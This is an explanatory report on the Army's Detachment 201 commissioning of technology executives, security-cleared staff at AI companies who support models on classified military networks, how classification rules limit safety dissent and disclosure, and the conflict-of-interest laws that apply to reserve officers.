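# Army Commissions for Technology Executives, Security-Cleared AI Staff, and Safety Dissent

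## Background: secret work and the people who do it at AI companies

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives with ties to Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. A second group joined in June 2026. Over the same period, AI companies built up teams with security clearances, which make a person eligible to see official secrets, to support their models on the military's closed networks.

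Army commissions and security clearances both place people with inside knowledge of AI systems under new duties to the government. Some of these people may come to think that a system, or a use of it, is dangerous, and want to object. The questions are whether also serving as an officer changes what an executive will object to, and whether a clearance changes what an employee can say and to whom.

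### What makes information secret

Classified information is information that the US government has formally marked secret because its release could damage national security. A company's trade secrets are not classified. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules. An official with written authority must decide to classify the information. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or be produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of several categories, such as military plans, weapons systems or intelligence sources. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that its release would do, and the severity of that damage determines the classification level.

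| Level | Expected harm from release | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | The delivery dates for a base's new radios |
| Secret | Serious damage | The plan for a naval patrol |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | The name of a spy inside a foreign weapons laboratory |

Officials in significant doubt are supposed to pick the lower level, or not to classify at all.

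One of the order's categories, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security, matters a good deal for AI safety. Suppose a tester finds that a military image-recognition model fails in fog. An enemy would want to know this, so the finding easily fits the category, but a safety researcher would also want to pass it on. A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it immediately, even before it is marked, and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Tests that a company runs on its public product for its own purposes would normally fall outside these rules.

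Under the same order, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. A person with authorised access who thinks information is improperly classified can challenge the marking and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, and is supposed to be protected from retribution. But a dangerous flaw can be legal and embarrassing and also useful to an enemy, in which case classifying it may well be proper. A person who files a challenge still may not disclose the information while the challenge is pending.

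### Who may see it

A security clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible for classified information up to a stated level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets defence contractors, and its *FAQs* explain how clearances work in industry. People cannot apply on their own. Their employer decides which jobs require access to secrets and puts them forward, but only the government can grant, deny or revoke a clearance. Foreign citizens are not eligible, though in rare cases they can receive a limited authorisation. An engineer assigned to keep her company's model running on a Secret network needs a Secret clearance, while a colleague doing the same job on the public chatbot needs none. Her clearance generally lasts only while she stays with a cleared employer and can expect to need it.

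A clearance alone does not entitle someone to read every classified file. The Obama administration's 2009 order makes access depend on a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that the person's work for the government requires that particular information. The engineer may need the model's error logs to repair it, but her clearance gives her no right to read the battle plan that an officer is drafting with the same model, because she does not need it for the repair. Under an older order on access, Executive Order 12968, printed in the Federal Register (1995), an authorised holder of the information decides who needs to know it. Under the 2009 definition, that decision is made within the executive branch. Neither order lets the person seeking access decide, so a researcher who suspects a pattern of misuse can't go through the files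 to check unless somebody has made that checking part of her work.

The government must grant a company its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before the company may take on classified work. Until then, none of its employees may see classified information under its contracts, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company cannot apply for itself; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold clearances. Officials also look at foreign ownership. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* describes the concern as a foreign interest with the power to direct the company's affairs in ways that put secrets or classified contracts at risk.

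DCSA gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The clearance made the company eligible for Top Secret work, but each employee still needed a personal clearance and a reason to see any given classified document.

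### Reserve officers

A reserve officer holds a military commission, a formal grant of rank and authority on behalf of the president, but serves part-time. A typical example is a surgeon at a city hospital who spends a few weeks a year with an Army medical unit. Reservists usually keep a civilian job, but the service can call them to full-time duty.

Most career officers take about sixteen years to reach lieutenant colonel. Through a direct commission, the service appoints a civilian as an officer on the basis of professional experience, so they skip some or all of those years. Army doctors and lawyers have long joined this way, though seldom at so high a rank. Officers must meet the same conditions for access to secrets as anyone else, but a commission also places them in a chain of command. An executive with a commission has a superior officer in the Army as well as a boss or board at the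 company, while a cleared engineer remains a civilian with a boss at the company.

### How the models reached classified networks

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, spread across classified networks in about two years. In May 2024 Microsoft placed a model built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection, for US intelligence agencies. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it, according to Manson (2024), *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. Claude followed in November 2024 through the data-analysis contractor Palantir, on a system rated Impact Level 6, the rating for networks that handle Secret data, according to Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions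 with the Department of War*, called his company the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier launch unless it counts only developers deploying their own models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI initially held off on a classified contract because it thought its safeguards were not ready, according to OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It reached an agreement at the end of February 2026, just as the department was breaking with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. On May 1, 2026 the War Department, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements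 cover Impact Level 6 and Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, but some of the eight companies were still settling their contracts, according to Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By September about 90% of the classified work that had run on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, a senior Pentagon official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

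### Dissent, disclosure and leaks

A safety researcher with a security clearance might discover that a model on a Secret network keeps labeling ambulances as military trucks, and that analysts trust its labels.

She can tell her manager, write a memo to the company's safety team or refuse to approve the next version. These are forms of safety dissent, which means objecting inside the organisation that a system or its use is dangerous. She can instead take the problem to someone outside the company with legal authority to hear it, such as an inspector general, a watchdog within a government agency. That is a lawful disclosure if she follows the rules for making one. Or she can give the details to a reporter, which is a leak.

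The law distinguishes leaking from reporting through the proper channel, though people often call both "whistleblowing". The Obama administration's order defines an unauthorised disclosure as passing classified information to an unauthorised recipient. Her motive, the truth of her warning and the size of the danger are not part of that definition. Telling a newspaper about the ambulances would therefore be a leak even if she were right, while telling the inspector general through the proper channel would not be, even if she were wrong.

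The same definition applies inside a company. Many of the researcher's colleagues will have no clearance, perhaps including the scientist who knows most about why the model fails. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can also agree to exclude some of a company's key managers from all classified information. If the researcher explains the problem in full to any of these people, she makes an unauthorised disclosure, even though the information stays within the firm. A cleared employee may therefore be free to object but unable to tell the person who could act on the objection the reason for it.

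Plenty of criticism does not depend on classified information. Before Google reached its classified agreement, more than 600 employees wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him not to let the military use the company's AI for classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). They objected to what such use might lead to, and nobody needed a clearance to sign. Some leaks also involve no classified information, such as when an employee sends an internal company memo to the press. The employee may break a confidentiality contract and lose their job, but the classification rules do not apply.

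### Why employees matter as a check

Regulators, judges and reporters mostly learn about a classified system late, if at all. The companies and the Pentagon announced the July 2025 agreements at the time but gave few details. The paperwork came out in September 2026, and only because the news site The Intercept had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The Intercept got more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflected a deployment on classified networks, and the site was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The same lawsuit revealed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely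 Say No*). Some OpenAI staff presumably knew this long before the public did.

Outsiders also can't assume that the military's version of a model behaves like the public version they can test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov, the line of models Anthropic built for national security agencies, has different safeguards from the civilian models and a usage policy with some of the civilian restrictions removed. Anthropic advertised that these models refuse less often when they handle classified material, and added that they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Only people who work in classified settings can use them, so an academic who tests the public Claude is studying a related but different system. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's summary,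 *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

That leaves government staff and the company's cleared employees. Government testers and lawyers do provide a check, but they answer to the institution that wants the system, and they may not know how the developer trained the model or which failures turned up during the work. The developer's employees often learn this early on.

The argument for employees as a check is only that someone who understands how the model fails should be able to warn someone who can act on it, not that an engineer should overrule a general. In its dispute with Anthropic, the department held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the department. Employees can also be wrong, especially when need-to-know rules let them see only part of an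 operation.

Employees who learn about secret work early may still lack the power to change it. Google made its agreement despite the letter from its staff, and the company reportedly has no right under the contract to veto lawful operational decisions. OpenAI lists "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" among the protections in its agreement. How much protection these researchers provide depends on what they get to see and whom they may tell.

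## Detachment 201: who was commissioned and what they do

Members of Detachment 201 serve as soldiers, and their companies are supposed to have no part in it, whereas a cleared engineer works on military systems because her employer has a contract to supply them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote when he joined that he had accepted his commission "in a personal capacity", according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. He also explained that the unit is named after the code 201, which a web server sends when it has created something new.

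### The seven officers

The Army swore in four executives on June 13, 2025 (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). Three more joined on June 10, 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026). At least two of the first four have since taken on new jobs.

| Officer | Joined | Position when commissioned | Latest known position |
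|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Same |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta | Same |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Chief executive and co-founder, Warp Sciences |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab (an AI startup); formerly chief research officer, OpenAI | Co-founder, Arda; the Army still listed him as an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab in June 2026 |
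| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare (internet infrastructure) | Same |
| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures (venture capital) | Same |
| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | Not stated; co-founder of Facebook AI Research and former vice president of products at Reddit | Not stated |

OpenAI no longer seems to employ any of the seven. McGrew left in November 2024, months before the Army commissioned him, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* reports that his new company, Arda, is developing AI for manufacturing and was trying to raise $70 million. Weil moved from running OpenAI's products to running its science project, then announced on April 17, 2026 that he was leaving,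 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). He now heads Warp Sciences, which uses AI and robotics to look for new medicines, according to *Kevin Weil*, a biography published by The Nature Conservancy, a charity on whose board he sits. In July 2026 the rocket company Stoke Space (2026) announced that he had joined its board too.

These moves change who in the unit could affect the safety of a frontier model. As OpenAI's chief product officer, Weil had a say in what the company released and when, so it would have mattered if his Army role had made him slower to object. He no longer has that say. Bosworth is now the clearest case, since he reports directly to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta develops its own frontier models. Sankar instead helps run Palantir, which brings other developers' models to the military and put Anthropic's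 Claude on a Secret network.

None of the eight companies the War Department named in May 2026 for its classified networks is known to employ a Detachment 201 officer. The people who keep models running on those networks are mostly civilians with security clearances.

### Rank, training and time

A lieutenant colonel in an ordinary unit typically commands a battalion of 300 to 1,000 soldiers, but the executives are unlikely to command anybody. According to Task & Purpose, most people who take direct commissions in the Army start lower, as captains or majors.

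By law the military can appoint a civilian as high as colonel, but the Senate must confirm an appointment at that rank, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). That requirement probably explains why the Army made the executives lieutenant colonels, one rank lower. The lower rank also meant that senators had no confirmation vote at which to ask what the executives would be doing. At the Pentagon, an officer often needs to be a lieutenant colonel just to attend meetings where many of the others outrank him, so the rank gives the executives access to senior officers but little authority over anyone.

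The first four officers trained for up to two weeks, partly online and partly at Fort Benning in Georgia. They covered fitness, marksmanship and basics such as how to wear the uniform and whom to salute. They skipped the Army's six-week course for direct-commission officers and its fitness test, although Army officials had at first told reporters the four would do both.

The Army seems to have required more of the second group. Its members must pass annual fitness tests, qualify with weapons, and train in first aid and in protection against chemical, biological and nuclear attack, an Army spokesman said in Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). They can still do part of the course online.

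These three signed eight-year contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days. An officer who served only the minimum for all eight years would give the Army about five months of full-time work. The three belong to the Army's cyber branch and serve as "individual mobilization augmentees", reservists whom the Army assigns individually to particular jobs instead of training them together as a local unit.

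The pay is probably not what attracts them. Military.com estimated that a new part-time lieutenant colonel earns roughly $10,000 a year, depending on hours. Sankar, who sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024, promised to give his Army pay to a charity for soldiers and their families. The Army says the officers joined out of patriotism. A congressional adviser told Military.com that he worried when he couldn't see what rich people were getting out of an arrangement. The officers do get regular contact with senior Army leaders, which would be valuable to anyone whose company sells to the Army. The Army has recusal and disclosure rules to address that concern.

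The Army says it has cut the time for a direct commission from more than 18 months to about six. Candidates for Detachment 201 need at least ten years of experience and a record of building up organisations, so the unit will probably stay small. But the Army is also opening direct commissions to people with three to five years in technology jobs, who can join as lieutenants or captains and serve in operational units or on commanders' staffs. This second route may matter more for AI safety, because people at that stage of their careers train and test models themselves and are often the first to see one fail. A large AI company could eventually have dozens of these employees serving as reserve officers, none of them well known enough to make the news.

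### What they have worked on

When the unit began, Col. Dave Butler, a spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the officers would advise on matters such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills. He did not expect the work to centre on established weapons programmes or large purchases.

A year later the Army named several areas that the first four officers had influenced. One was data analysis of munitions supply chains, which might reveal, for example, that several kinds of shell all depend on a fuse from a single factory. Another was investment in the "organic industrial base", the Army's own arsenals, depots and ammunition plants. The officers had also contributed to strategies for autonomous systems and for defending against drones.

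The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, gave a little more detail about the officers' work in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). He said they had spent time with units to learn what was going on there, and had helped the Army work out how to place software developers in fighting units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which tries out new technology. They had also looked for ways to speed up the manufacture of critical munitions and helped adapt methods from self-driving cars to robots that fly or travel by sea.

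The public knows little beyond this. The Army has not said how many hours each officer served, who worked on what, or which decisions their advice changed. When DefenseScoop asked for more, a spokesperson repeated the list from the press release. Outsiders cannot check the claim that the officers "influenced key initiatives," though it may well be true. The three newer officers had no projects in mid-June 2026 because the Army was still reviewing their financial disclosure forms.

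Miller described one officer's role individually, saying that Sankar is not allowed to work on AI programmes in his reserve job but has been very helpful on managing talent across the Army. The restriction makes it harder for Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, to steer the Army towards his company's products. It also means that one of the people who know most about how the military uses AI has no official reason, as an officer, to examine an AI system and report that it is unsafe. Other members may have more room to do so, since somebody in the unit worked on autonomous systems.

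No public account mentions any of the seven testing an AI system for safety or objecting to one. So little is on record that this is weak evidence about what they do in private. But it suggests that the Army did not set up the unit as a check on AI, and that any influence on safety would be a side effect of who its members are.

### The case for a uniform

The Pentagon has used civilian advisers and consultants for decades, and DefenseScoop asked Miller why these executives could not advise the Army as civilians too. He answered first that they wanted to serve in uniform, and that the law on direct commissions lets the Army recognise their education and expertise with a higher rank than a new lieutenant's. He added that the officers are deployable, and that troops see a difference when an adviser wears the uniform, gets dirty alongside them and accepts the risk of being shot at.

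How much the commission matters depends on the work. If an executive spends a week in the field with the 4th Infantry Division to find out why soldiers dislike a piece of software, a shared uniform could well make them more candid. It could also make them less candid, since a private may not want to tell a lieutenant colonel that the Army's new system is useless. The uniform matters much less in a Pentagon office, where civilians advise generals every day. The Army could legally deploy Meta's chief technology officer, but it seems unlikely to send someone with two weeks of training near combat.

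Butler gave a better reason, which is that the Army has often brought in top talent during a war and now wants to do so beforehand, to prepare for a war and deter one. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Military.com that a war in the Indo-Pacific would require more people like this. She would look beyond the technology industry to logistics experts at companies like UPS and FedEx. The Army can order a reservist to report when a war starts, whereas a consultant can turn down a contract. Until recently, the Army also needed more than 18 months to commission a civilian expert, which is too slow in an emergency.

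This argument justifies having technical experts in the reserve, but it doesn't settle who they should be. A retired executive, or an engineer from a company with no military business, could be just as ready for a war and would have fewer interests to declare. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported putting senior technologists in uniform, but almost all criticised how the Army had done it.

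Unlike a consultant's contract, a commission also puts the executives under military law in some circumstances. This is one of the main practical differences between an officer and an adviser, though Miller did not list it among the advantages.

### The Navy's version

The Navy is now building its own unit, the Navy Innovation Unit, which is in some ways more directly relevant to AI companies. In June 2026, it began recruiting senior engineers and software architects in fields that include AI and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. Navy's *NAVY CALLS ON TECH EXPERTS AND INNOVATORS TO ADVISE MODERNIZATION INITIATIVES* (2026). Recruits would keep their civilian careers.

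The Navy's new innovation unit will start with 25 people. Fifteen are already Navy reservists and work at leading Silicon Valley organisations. *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reports that Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy responsible for personnel and the reserves, told an industry conference in November 2026 that the other ten are founders and chief executives who will come straight from the private sector. About 300 people applied for those ten places. Kohlmann admitted that the Navy cannot match private-sector pay, and said it competes by offering people important problems and a chance to serve their country.

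The Navy has given different accounts of the ranks. Kohlmann has spoken of lieutenant commanders and commanders, and a commander is equivalent to an Army lieutenant colonel. But a Navy official said a board could appoint people at any rank from ensign, the lowest, to captain, according to Task & Purpose's *New officers in Navy tech unit could join at ranks as high*. A Navy captain is equivalent to an Army colonel, the rank the Army avoided. All the new officers attend the same five-week school in Rhode Island as Navy doctors and lawyers, where the lessons include military law and ethics.

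In Breaking Defense's *Navy sees scores of applications for tech-focused Reserve unit, mirroring Army push*, Kohlmann said the Navy had asked the Army how to market and structure such a programme. The Marine Corps had activated a similar unit in 2023, two years before Detachment 201, so the Army's idea was less new than the publicity suggested.

Officers in the Navy unit must hold, or be eligible for, a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that the government keeps in separately controlled groups. The Navy wants them to build things as well as give advice. They will work remotely, on flexible schedules, in small teams that test prototypes. A member could therefore spend the week evaluating a model at an AI company and the weekend building a classified tool for the Navy, perhaps with the same kind of model. If she learned during her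 Navy work that the model fails in a dangerous way, she might be unable to tell her colleagues at the company, even if their version had the same flaw.

Rules about which projects a member may take could prevent some of this. The Army requires the executives it commissions to disclose their finances and complete ethics training. When Task & Purpose asked whether the Navy's officers would have to do the same, the Navy did not respond.

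### Earlier and foreign examples

"There's plenty of precedent for this," Butler said when the Army announced Detachment 201. The best-known American example is William Knudsen, a president of General Motors who ran much of the country's arms production in the Second World War. In January 1942 the Army made him a lieutenant general and its director of production, according to the U.S. Air Force's *LIEUTENANT GENERAL WILLIAM SIGNIUS KNUDSEN*. Nobody else has entered the Army from civilian life at such a high rank, according to The American Legion's *Lt. Gen. William S. Knudsen*. He later coordinated the B-29 bomber programme.

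But Knudsen did not keep his job. He had already resigned from General Motors to work for the government for $1 a year, according to Military Trader's *Remembering ‘Big Bill’*. Near the end of the war he privately asked whether he could come back. Alfred Sloan, the company's chairman, turned him down on the grounds that he was 65, according to Military.com's *Company Chief Puts Country over Self During WWII*. (Sloan was 70.)

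Knudsen brought his knowledge of mass production from General Motors to the Army. He served full-time and no longer worked at the company, so he had no job there to take anything back to. His service shows that an industrialist can be very useful in uniform, which few people dispute, but we can learn little from it about an officer who returns to a company job the next morning.

A closer match is Britain's Engineer and Logistic Staff Corps, a part of the British Army Reserve whose members have civilian careers in engineering and logistics and give the army senior-level advice in those fields. The idea dates from 1860, when the secretary of the Institution of Civil Engineers proposed a volunteer corps to arrange troop transport and the building of defences in case of an invasion. During the Covid pandemic, members of the corps helped create the temporary Nightingale hospitals.

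The British corps is good evidence that a peacetime corps of part-time experts can work and last for generations, but not that the arrangement would be as simple for AI. Its members can easily share most of what they know without giving away anything their employers sell. A railway manager, for example, can tell a general how many trains a line will carry in a day. The army can also get a second opinion on a bridge, which behaves the same way whichever company's engineer inspects it. With an AI model, the developer may be the only one who knows how it was trained or where it tends to fail, and an adviser who works there has to decide how much of that to pass on.

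The most relevant case comes from Israel, where reservists took AI skills from technology companies into military work. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, including officers who knew how to build large language models and rejoined Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. According to a Guardian investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, some came from Google, Meta and Microsoft, and they helped the unit develop its own language model for surveillance. Google said its employees' work as reservists is not connected to the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. The army did not answer questions about how it keeps such models from making inaccuracies and biases worse.

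The Israeli military also bought AI in the ordinary way. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before the attack. A company can set conditions on such a sale or refuse it, and its staff can protest, as Microsoft workers did over supplying the Israeli military.

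Nobody at Google or Meta had the same chance to object to the Unit 8200 model, because their companies were not selling it. A developer's usage policy covers its products, not what its employees know how to do. The Guardian's account does not suggest that the reservists took code or models from their employers, and they may not have needed to.

Detachment 201's role is very different from that of the Israeli officers, who worked in a wartime intelligence unit. As far as anyone outside the Army can tell, its members give advice for a few weeks a year at most. The Navy's hands-on engineers and the Army's younger direct-commission officers are more similar to the Israeli officers. If the United States went to war, it could call them up and have them build a system that their own companies had declined to supply on safety grounds.

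## Conflicts of interest: what the ethics rules cover

A Detachment 201 officer whose company sells to the military may have a financial conflict of interest, a dual loyalty, or both. A financial conflict arises when his official work could make or lose money for him, his family or his employer. Dual loyalty means owing duties to two organisations whose interests can differ on the same question, even when no money is at stake. Suppose an executive has sold all his company stock and gives his Army pay to charity, and his company asks him whether to delay a model that his Army superiors are waiting for. He gains nothing from the Army by advising against the delay, but he may still find it hard to recommend it.

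The ethics rules cover money at length but barely address loyalty, and the Army wanted some loyalty from the executives. "Part of this is getting them on the inside," Army spokesman Steve Warren said of the decision to give them ranks, adding, "We want them invested" (Mayes-Osterman, 2025, *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*, USA TODAY).

### The criminal statute

The main rule on financial conflicts is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It bars government officers and employees from taking part in official matters in which they know that they, or certain people and organisations close to them, have a financial interest. A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

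The law applies only if the officer participates "personally and substantially". Advising, recommending, approving, disapproving and investigating all count. When reporters asked in June 2025 what oversight the new unit would have, Warren answered that the executives were "not making acquisition decisions", according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves*. But an officer who makes no acquisition decisions can still break the law by recommending what the Army should buy.

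He must also be working on a "particular matter". The statute's examples include contracts, claims, applications and arrests. Federal ethics regulations extend the term to any decision that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct class of them, such as the makers of drone jammers, so choosing a jammer counts. The term doesn't cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group, such as how many weeks recruits should train. The Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance & Disqualification Statement* (2025), written for the department's part-time advisers, likewise warns them against working on matters that affect their employer or "the class of entities" to which it belongs.

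The matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. This phrase comes from the regulations and the department's guidance; the statute itself requires only that the person have a financial interest in the matter. The test requires a close causal link and a real chance of gain or loss. Canceling a company's Army contract clearly meets it, because the company loses revenue. The link is too loose if the Army teaches soldiers to write software and a few of them later take jobs at the company.

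Finally, the law treats certain other people's interests as the officer's own. These are the interests of his spouse, minor children and business partners, any organisation he serves as an officer, director or employee, and anyone with whom he is negotiating for a job. Bosworth would therefore have a conflict in any particular matter that affects Meta's finances, even if he owned no Meta stock. Pullara's position may be more complicated because he works in venture capital. Under the department's guidance, an investor in a private fund has a conflict over both the fund and the assets it holds. If Pullara has money in his firm's funds, lawyers may have to check each Army task against a long list of startups.

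Under a separate law, Defense Department personnel must stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party for two years after leaving that employer, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024). Weil left OpenAI in spring 2026. If the rule covers reserve officers on the same terms, he must stay out of OpenAI's military contracts until about spring 2028, whether or not he still has shares.

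The rules exempt small holdings. An officer may ignore stock in a company if he, his spouse and his minor children together own no more than $15,000 of it. For funds that invest in a single sector, the limit is $50,000. These exemptions cover only the investment, so an executive who sold all but $14,000 of his stock would still have a conflict through his job at the company.

The official responsible for appointing an officer can also grant him a waiver. The officer must first disclose the interest in full, and the official must find in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the officer's work. Anyone can ask for a copy of the waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it. The Pentagon's ethics office describes waivers as rare, and public accounts of Detachment 201 do not mention any.

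Prosecutions are rare too. TRAC, a project that compiles federal enforcement records, listed two under section 208 for fiscal year 2026, though the year had not yet ended. The protection comes mostly from lawyers who review a task before the officer starts it. Officers have good reason to consult them because, according to the ethics office, following an ethics official's advice in good faith usually protects them from punishment. So a lawyer inside the military, rather than a judge, usually decides what counts as a conflict.

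### When a reservist counts as a government employee

Section 208 binds only government officers and employees, and a reservist is not always one of them. The U.S. Code's *§ 2105. Employee* treats reservists as private citizens when they are off active duty, and even when they are on active duty for training. *§ 202. Definitions* overrides that rule for the conflict-of-interest laws by making a reserve officer a "special government employee" during active duty for training. This category is mainly for people who serve the government for no more than 130 days in a 365-day period.

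| What the reserve officer is doing | Status under the conflict-of-interest laws |
|---|---|
| Working at the company, off duty | Not a government employee |
| Drilling without active-duty orders | Unclear |
| On active duty solely for training | Special government employee |
| Serving involuntarily, for example after a wartime call-up | Special government employee |
| Volunteering for more than 130 days of extended active duty | Full government officer |

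Section 208 applies in full to special government employees, but some other rules are looser for them. They are exempt from the rule that bars regular officials from accepting private pay for government work, so Meta could lawfully keep paying Bosworth for the days he spends in uniform.

They also have more freedom to represent their companies. Under the ethics office's guide, they may not represent anyone before the government on a contract or similar matter that they worked on as officials. Once they have served the department for more than 60 days in a year, the bar extends to every such matter pending in the department. A member who served only the required fourteen days would stay under that threshold, and could advise a general on recruiting and try to sell the same general software later that week.

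An officer who serves much longer loses these freedoms. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that a reserve officer who had stayed on active duty beyond 130 days counted as a regular officer under the law on paid representation unless an exception applied to him, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird* (1994).

The unclear row in the table could matter for Detachment 201. Reservists do much of their ordinary service in drill periods, which legally are not active duty and which section 202 does not mention. A prosecutor could argue that a drilling officer fits the general definition of someone who performs temporary duties for the government. A defence lawyer would reply that Congress has declared that such a reservist is not an employee, with exceptions only for certain kinds of active duty. The public accounts do not give the executives' duty status when they advise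 the Army, which they often do remotely.

The Army's internal rules may make this gap less important. *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) reports that Army spokesman Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard said the Joint Ethics Regulation, the military's ethics code, governs the unit's officers. The military can enforce that code even where a criminal charge would fail.

### What the Army has said about recusal

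In June 2025 Military.com reported that the first four executives "will not recuse themselves" from business dealings with the Defense Department. Recusal means staying out of an official matter because of a personal interest in it. A year later Howard told DefenseScoop that recusal from any matter affecting the members' financial interests "is mandatory". He said that members must also file a confidential financial disclosure, OGE Form 450, and take ethics training every year, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars members from choosing vendors.

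These statements do not strictly contradict each other, although they sound like a reversal. Military.com was writing about business dealings with the department in general. Recusal from all of those would require an officer to stop selling to the Pentagon in his civilian job too, which the law has never required of a part-time officer. Howard was describing a narrower duty to stay out of Army tasks that could affect the officer's own finances. An executive can do that and still run a company with large military contracts.

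Military.com did not quote any official as saying that the executives were exempt from the conflict laws, and the Army could not have exempted them by announcement. Section 208, which dates from 1962, applied to their covered duty from the start unless they received a waiver.

The Army's procedures may still have become stricter. Military.com's sources complained that there was almost no systematic oversight, and Warren's answer at the time did not mention recusal. But some legal screening existed within a month of the swearing-in. On July 7, 2025, Sankar told USA TODAY that he had to work on things where he had no conflict, "as determined by lawyers". The same article reported that military lawyers review the executives' disclosure forms and can order them to sell investments. It is unclear whether lawyers reviewed every task that early.

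The review of each task matters more than the ban on choosing vendors, because a company can benefit long before the Army chooses a vendor. An officer could help his employer without seeing any bids, for example by persuading the Army that its next radio needs a feature only that employer offers. Howard told Business Insider that members were also "directly advising our teams in making technical system changes". Changes to a system already in use can easily affect its supplier.

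Outsiders can't check how well the reviews work because the ethics office does not release Form 450 to the public and the Army has not published the lawyers' decisions. A rival company that suspected favouritism would not know which tasks an executive had turned down or which ones a lawyer had approved.

### Sankar's restriction and the watchdog's complaint

The best public evidence that the rules have some force is the Army's decision to keep Sankar off AI programmes. Palantir won a $795 million Army contract in May 2025, according to Mayes-Osterman, and most of its Pentagon work involves AI systems that analyse data and suggest possible targets. Sankar holds stock and options worth more than $200 million, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, and almost any large Army AI programme could affect the value of those holdings. He was assigned to recruitment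 and talent instead, which he called "a safe space".

We know less about the other three original members. An Army spokesman told USA TODAY that they would work on autonomy, human performance and the industrial base, but did not say who would do what. Autonomy is much closer to what AI companies sell than recruiting is. Shortly before Bosworth joined, Meta had announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to pursue military contracts in AI and augmented reality. If Bosworth advised on autonomy, a lawyer should have asked whether his advice could help that partnership.

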